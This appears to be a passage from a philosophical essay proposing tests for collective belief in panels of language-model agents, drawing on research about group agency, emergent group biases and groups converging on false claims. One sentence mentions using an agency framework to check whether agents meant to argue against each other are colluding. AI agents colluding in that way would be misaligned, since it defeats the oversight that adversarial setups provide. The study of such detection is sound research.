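A test for belief in the panel has to rule out three other explanations. The verdict may only summarise what the members think. The belief may belong to one agent or person, such as the agent that writes up the votes or the engineer who chose the order of the claims. Or "the panel believes the trial is reliable" may be a description that we could apply whatever the panel did. For example, if the panel doesn't recommend the drug, we could still say that it trusts the trial but is being cautious.

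The five tests below apply the accounts of belief and content in earlier sections to the painkiller panel. They are proposals rather than published procedures. Engineers should also run each test on systems that ought to fail it, such as a panel that votes by tossing coins, to check that the test isn't too easy.

### Five tests for the trial panel

**Action.** In half of the runs, the engineers change the recording panel's stored entry from "trial 17: reliable" to "trial 17: not reliable", without changing the members, their votes or the trial report. They then ask the system for treatment advice, an answer about dosage, and a list of trials to re-examine. The recording panel passes if all three outputs change in ways that suit its goals. The counting panel fails because nothing it does later depends on the entry.

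A single line of code can make a label trigger an action, so the engineers should include tasks that nobody had in mind when writing the software. They should also withhold the trial report from the drafting agent, which might otherwise judge the claim from the report and ignore the entry. Even then, the system might accept the verdict only when giving advice. Asking it whether the hospital should pay to repeat the trial would help to show whether the verdict still affects its answers when the purpose changes.

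One test is whether the panel draws inferences from the claims it has accepted. Suppose three members decide that trial 17 used tablets from batch 40, and on another day three different members decide that batch 40 contained too little of the drug. Nobody votes on whether trial 17 tested the intended dose, and no model could have learned the answer in training, because the engineers invented both facts. The panel passes if it later says that the trial didn't test the intended dose, and stops saying so when the engineers delete either entry from its record. Repairing contradictions between entries would be further evidence of the same kind.

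With this test, we can mistake one agent's reasoning for the panel's. The software may paste both entries into one context, where a single agent draws the conclusion. Committees also reason through their members, so this objection isn't decisive. But if the rest of the system never uses the conclusion, there seems to be little reason to credit it to anything except that agent.

To test whether the panel responds to evidence, the engineers send a retraction notice through its own feed without calling a new vote. The verdict should change, and it should stay the same when they only alter the report's typeface or lengthen its summary. They also need reports whose tidiness doesn't match the soundness of the trial. If the panel approves 90 of 100 tidy reports of unsound trials but only 15 of 100 untidy reports of sound ones, it is responding to tidiness.

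A filter that searches for the word "retracted" could pass the simplest version of this test. The engineers can catch it by sending a notice that retracts a different trial, or one saying that an investigation has cleared trial 17.

The engineers reword the question, asking whether trial 17 is reliable, whether it is unreliable, and whether a repeat would probably find the same thing. They also replace the members one at a time with agents that run on different models. The panel passes if its answers stay consistent and it can still give its reasons after every original member has been replaced.

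Fukushima tried something close to the rewording half of this test. Groups of 32 agents discussed four false claims about the climate, and then versions reworded to deny what the originals affirmed. With one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, most agents affirmed the originals after discussion, and at least 98% affirmed the reworded versions. A group that affirms either a claim or its denial, depending on which one it is given, has no stable belief about the matter.

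New members may give the old verdict because they learned from the same text as the old members, so the engineers should also try replacing the members and deleting the record. If the panel still reaches the same verdict, it probably comes from the members. The strongest evidence for a group belief would be a panel that keeps its verdict because of the grounds in its record, even though its new members would vote no if they started afresh. The panel would also have to give up the verdict when those grounds fail. Otherwise, the engineers may have shown only that a database keeps what someone wrote in it.

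**Prediction.** One team of engineers describes how each member of the panel tends to vote and how the rule combines the votes. Another describes the panel as a single believer that has the beliefs in its record and wants to keep unreliable trials out of treatment advice. Both teams write down predictions for 200 new situations, such as a drug shortage or a patient's complaint. The panel passes if the second description predicts better than the first when both are about the same length.

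The limit on length is necessary because a complete copy of the software would predict everything. But it also means the belief team can cheat by choosing a poor description of the members as its rival. The belief team has to fix the panel's beliefs and goals in advance, because otherwise it could explain any result by adjusting one or the other.

### Attitude, content and what the tests assume

Most of the tests assess whether the panel has the attitude of belief more than what the belief is about. When they do assess content, they rely on a theory of content that not everyone accepts.

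| Test | Bears mainly on | Theory of content it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Action | attitude | Millikan's, if used to find content: the verdict means whatever condition explains why acting on it has worked |
| Inference | attitude, and content if inferences fix meaning | molecularism or holism |
| Evidence | both | tracking theories |
| Rewording and replacement | attitude | shared use, because the engineers must already know which sentences mean the same |
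| Prediction | both | interpretationism |

The action test would give much the same result if "reliable" meant "well written up", as long as the system based its advice on well-written reports. The evidence test separates those two meanings better than the other tests. But someone who thinks that content depends on history could reject all five tests, because a panel with no history of selection could pass them. The tests also don't detect consciousness, so Overgaard and Salice could accept that a panel passes every test and still say that it believes nothing.

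### Pettit's criteria

In *How to tell if a group is an agent* (2014), Pettit argues that in practice only interpersonal interaction, direct or indirect, can establish that a group is an agent. The group agents we recognise can all make contracts and commitments with others, as individual people can, which distinguishes them from fictions that serve as fronts for individuals. For a group to have the rationality that any agent needs, its members have to give it an identity and integrity of its own.

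On Pettit's view, a group must be organised to have beliefs. It has to act flexibly, as its goals require. Its members must knowingly, though not necessarily voluntarily, go along with a voice that guides the group. That voice can be a spokesperson they authorise or one they construct together, perhaps by voting. The group can then make commitments and honour them.

A doctor could apply this test to a panel by getting a commitment from it. Suppose the panel tells her that trial 17 is reliable and promises to let her know if it changes its view. Months later, a retraction notice arrives. If the panel withdraws the verdict and tells her without an engineer's help, it has kept its promise. If an engineer sees the notice, corrects the record and writes to her, the commitment was really the engineer's. The counting panel can't keep such a promise, because nothing in it lasts until the notice arrives.

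The requirement that members knowingly go along with the group is harder to apply. Agents generally follow their instructions, but it isn't clear that this is enough, especially if they don't know the group exists.

Pettit's criteria also require more than belief seems to need. A dog can believe that there is food in its bowl without being able to make a contract, so a panel could fail the criteria and still have simpler beliefs. Meeting them would nonetheless be good evidence of belief, because a panel can't reliably report changes in its view unless it keeps track of that view.

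### A causal measure of collective agency

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond rely on behaviour instead. They count a group as an agent if we can predict what it does by treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed. Their method is close to a mathematical version of the prediction test.

A causal game is a diagram in which some points stand for decisions, some for chance events and some for how well each agent does, with arrows showing which points affect which. Each point has a mechanism, which determines how its value depends on the points with arrows leading to it. For a decision, the mechanism is the agent's policy, such as "vote yes if the report is tidy". A policy can depend on other mechanisms. For example, if tidy reports no longer tended to come from sound trials, a sensible agent would adopt a different policy.

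Something is an agent with a particular goal if its policy is always a best response. Let U measure how well an outcome meets the goal, and let c be any setting of the other mechanisms. The policy s that the agent adopts in c must satisfy

E[U | s, c] ≥ E[U | s′, c]

for every alternative policy s′, where E is the expected value.

By this definition alone, everything is an agent. If U is 5 whatever happens, every policy has an expected value of 5, so no alternative is ever better, and a falling rock counts as an agent with U as its goal. This description of the rock makes no false predictions, but only because it doesn't rule anything out.

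Jørgensen and colleagues therefore also require, for *non-trivial* agency, that the agent's policy differ between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. The panel would have to change how it judges reports when the world starts working differently. Giving different verdicts on different reports isn't enough, because a single fixed policy can do that.

The condition excludes the rock but not every trivial case. A panel that changed its policy between settings for no good reason would still satisfy the definition under the constant goal, because every policy is a best response to that goal. So anyone who uses the definition to argue that a panel is an agent should also choose a goal that some policies fail to serve.

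To get from many agents to one, they compare a detailed diagram containing every member with a simple diagram containing a single agent. A translation matches the diagrams' variables and turns changes that an engineer could make to the members into changes to the single agent's situation. The simple diagram is a valid abstraction if we always get the same answer whether we change the detailed system and summarise the result, or translate the change first and work out what the single agent would do.

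Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of a common design for systems that learn from rewards. An actor chooses whichever action a critic scores highest, and the critic's only goal is to predict the reward accurately, so neither has the goal of obtaining the reward. Suppose action A brings a reward 30% of the time and action B 60% of the time. The critic learns these probabilities and the actor chooses B. If engineers swap the probabilities, the critic's scores change and the actor switches to A. A single agent with the goal of obtaining the reward would do the same, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove that treating the actor and critic as one such agent is a valid abstraction. A group can therefore have a goal, in this sense, that none of its members has.

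Agents that share a goal don't always behave like a single agent. Suppose two agents each score 1 point if they both choose left, 2 points if they both choose right, and nothing otherwise. If each only responds to what the other is doing, they can both keep choosing left, since neither gains by switching alone. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick right. The pair does behave like a single agent if each chooses assuming the other will adapt.

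Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group is at most a trivial agent if no member's policy responds to how anything else works and the simple diagram keeps every detail on which the group's decision depends. This seems to apply to the counting panel, whose weights, prompts and voting rule stay the same whatever happens in the world of trials. The diagram has to keep those details because, if it recorded only that a report had arrived, the panel would seem to change its policy whenever the reports changed.

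To measure collective agency, researchers simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from some pollution by their own country and are harmed by the world total, to different degrees. The researchers reduced the citizens' preference for pollution by varying amounts and calculated how much each country would then pollute. They trained a neural network on 1,000 such changes to convert them into changes in the preferences of five single agents, one per country. The table shows how well the five-agent description predicted pollution after 500 other changes, compared with assuming that the changes had no effect.

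| Voting rule | Error, assuming no effect | Error, countries as agents | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | −9.3% |

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, citizens report their preferences, payments give them a reason to report honestly, and the country picks the level with the greatest total benefit. The median rule picks the middle vote. Under the last rule, a randomly drawn citizen decides for everyone, so the country in effect wants something different after each draw.

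These percentages aren't a precise scale of agency. With the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, the single-agent description is provably exact, so the missing 5% comes from errors in estimating it. The random dictator scores low partly because the draw can't be predicted. The country with the best score has a goal that is just the sum of its citizens' goals, so a group can do very well on this measure and still be, in one sense, a summary of its members.

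More importantly, the framework measures goal-directed agency and not belief. The paper's only formal treatment of belief is a list of which other things an agent takes to be agents and what it thinks they want. To measure whether a panel believes that trial 17 is reliable, we would need to add at least three things:

- A separate variable for the panel's view of the trial. Since advice depends on concern about harm as well as on belief, engineers would have to vary the evidence and the stakes independently, and the variable should respond only to the evidence.
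- Several decisions that depend on this one variable, such as advice, dosage and whether to pay for a repeat.
- A theory of content, to settle whether the variable stands for soundness or for tidiness.

Jørgensen and colleagues suggest applying their framework to groups of language-model agents, for example to check whether agents meant to argue against each other are colluding. They report no experiments of this kind.

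### Group tendencies that members lack

Other researchers have found in experiments that groups of language models show tendencies that single agents don't. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, used the word-matching naming game with agents that remember their last five encounters. For 11 pairs of words and four models, they compared the word an agent prefers before it has any memories with the word a whole group settles on.

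In groups of 24, interaction sometimes strengthened the agents' initial preference, sometimes created a preference where agents had none, and sometimes reversed it. The group's preference also depended on its size. A single agent running on Llama 3.1 leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". Agents running on GPT-4o began with no preference between "White" and "African", yet groups settled on "African" 60% of the time with three agents, 72% with 10 and 98% with 100. With 1,000 agents the outcome was practically certain. For other models and words, the size at which this happened ranged from two agents to about 10,000.

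A group's preference for a word isn't a belief, though, because nothing in the game could count as evidence for "African" and the group draws no conclusions from its choice.

Flint and colleagues could study such large groups because they simulated them from a table of one agent's probabilities instead of running a model for every choice. The table lists how likely the agent was to pick each word in every possible state of its memory. An agent can remember up to five encounters, each with four possible combinations of words, so there are 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 states. These probabilities were enough to produce groups that reversed the agent's first choice. The reversal is new relative to that first choice, but it follows from the choices the agent would make after various encounters.

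Fukushima's groups are more like panels, because they discussed claims that were true or false. The study sets out to predict what a group will conclude from two quantities measured on a single agent. One is how far the wording of the claim inclines the agent towards the right answer before it reads any messages. The other is how many of the others' messages it reads. Fukushima also used 31,824 separate queries to measure how much each message moves an agent. The chance that the agent gives the right answer is roughly

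1 / (1 + e^−(h + m)),

where h is the effect of the wording and m is the combined effect of the messages.

Before running any groups, Fukushima registered an initial prediction that a group could not end in a wrong consensus if its members read, on average, fewer than 6.4 of the other 31 agents' messages. The prediction failed. In 1,414 runs, the right answer won less than half the time from every starting point, and only 28% to 45% of the time even when three quarters of the agents began with it.

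The mistake was in the value of h, for which Fukushima had used an average from other claims. That average, about 0.94, implies that an agent without messages is right 72% of the time. For the four claims in the experiment, h was between 0.16 and 0.55, which implies 54% to 63%, and with these values the same formula reproduced the results. On another model, Fukushima measured h separately for each of eight claims and predicted whether a group would end up right, end up wrong or depend on its starting point. The predictions were correct in 15 of 16 conditions. Agents that each lean slightly towards the truth can thus form a group that settles on a falsehood, and a researcher can predict this by studying one agent.

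### Measuring what the whole adds

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose a general way to check whether a group is more than the sum of its parts. They divide the information that parts carry about some target into three kinds. Unique information comes from only one part, redundant information is available from several, and synergistic information is available only from parts taken together. For two parts X₁ and X₂ and a target Y,

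I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic.

All the information that two fair coins give about whether they landed differently is synergistic, because neither coin alone gives any, but both together settle the question. Riedl and Rosas call a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter to its task. Copies of an agent can supply only redundant information if they always act alike. The results depend on what researchers count as a part, which target and timescale they choose, and how they measure redundancy.

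Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for synergy in groups of ten agents playing a guessing game. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate, and they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all adjusted the same way, the total would swing back and forth, so they needed to play different roles. Riedl tested 200 groups in each of three conditions: plain instructions, a separate persona for each agent, and personas plus an instruction to think about what the others might do.

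One of Riedl's measures compares how well the group's current error predicts its next error with the sum of how well each member's guess predicts it. The group's error did better on average in all three conditions. Only the agents told to think about others also became reliably coordinated around the target, but success rates didn't differ significantly between conditions. When Riedl compared each group with shuffled versions of its own data, only about 3.5% of groups were significant at the 5% level. That is no more than we would expect by chance, so the strong evidence comes from pooling all the groups.

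Riedl warns that synergy doesn't imply sophisticated cognition, since it also arises in very simple systems. The counting panel is an example. In the invented set of 100 trials, 40 are sound and each member detects one kind of flaw. One bit is the information in a fair coin toss, and a single member's vote gives about 0.17 bits about whether a trial is sound. Three times that is 0.51 bits, but the three votes together determine whether the trial is sound, which gives 0.97 bits. The votes are therefore highly synergistic, even though the panel has no memory and makes no inferences. Under majority rule the panel approves all 100 trials, so its verdict uses none of this information.

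### Why predictability from members doesn't settle the question

A group can have a property that its members lack without having a mind. A traffic jam can move backwards along a road while every car in it moves forwards, and nobody thinks the jam has beliefs. To count as a belief, a group's new tendency would also have to function as one and have content.

Being able to predict a group's behaviour from its members also does not show that the group has no beliefs. The actor and the critic completely determine what their pair does, yet the pair pursues a reward that neither is aiming at. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, a description of the group as one agent is valid only if it agrees with the detailed description of the members. If predictability from members ruled out group agency, no group could meet that standard.

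We should also distinguish the members' opinions from their dispositions. In Fukushima's experiment, a poll of the agents before the discussion would have suggested that the group would get the claims right, but a formula for how agents respond to messages predicted that it would get them wrong. So explaining a group entirely by its members may require knowing their dispositions as well as their opinions. This doesn't yet support a separate group belief, because most of the agents had also adopted the wrong answer by the end of the discussion, so the summative account still describes the final state.

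Better evidence would come from a panel whose verdict persisted while its members' dispositions changed. Suppose engineers replaced the members of the recording panel with agents that ran on other models and responded quite differently to reports and messages. The engineers would need a new table of probabilities for each set of members. If "the panel believes that trial 17 is reliable" still predicted the panel's advice, its inferences and its response to a retraction, that short description would capture a pattern that no single table shows. Rupert could still reply that the new members believe the same thing after reading the record, which would make the panel's belief redundant. The engineers could check this by asking the members about the trial without giving them the record, but members who didn't call the trial reliable then might still believe it is while using the record.
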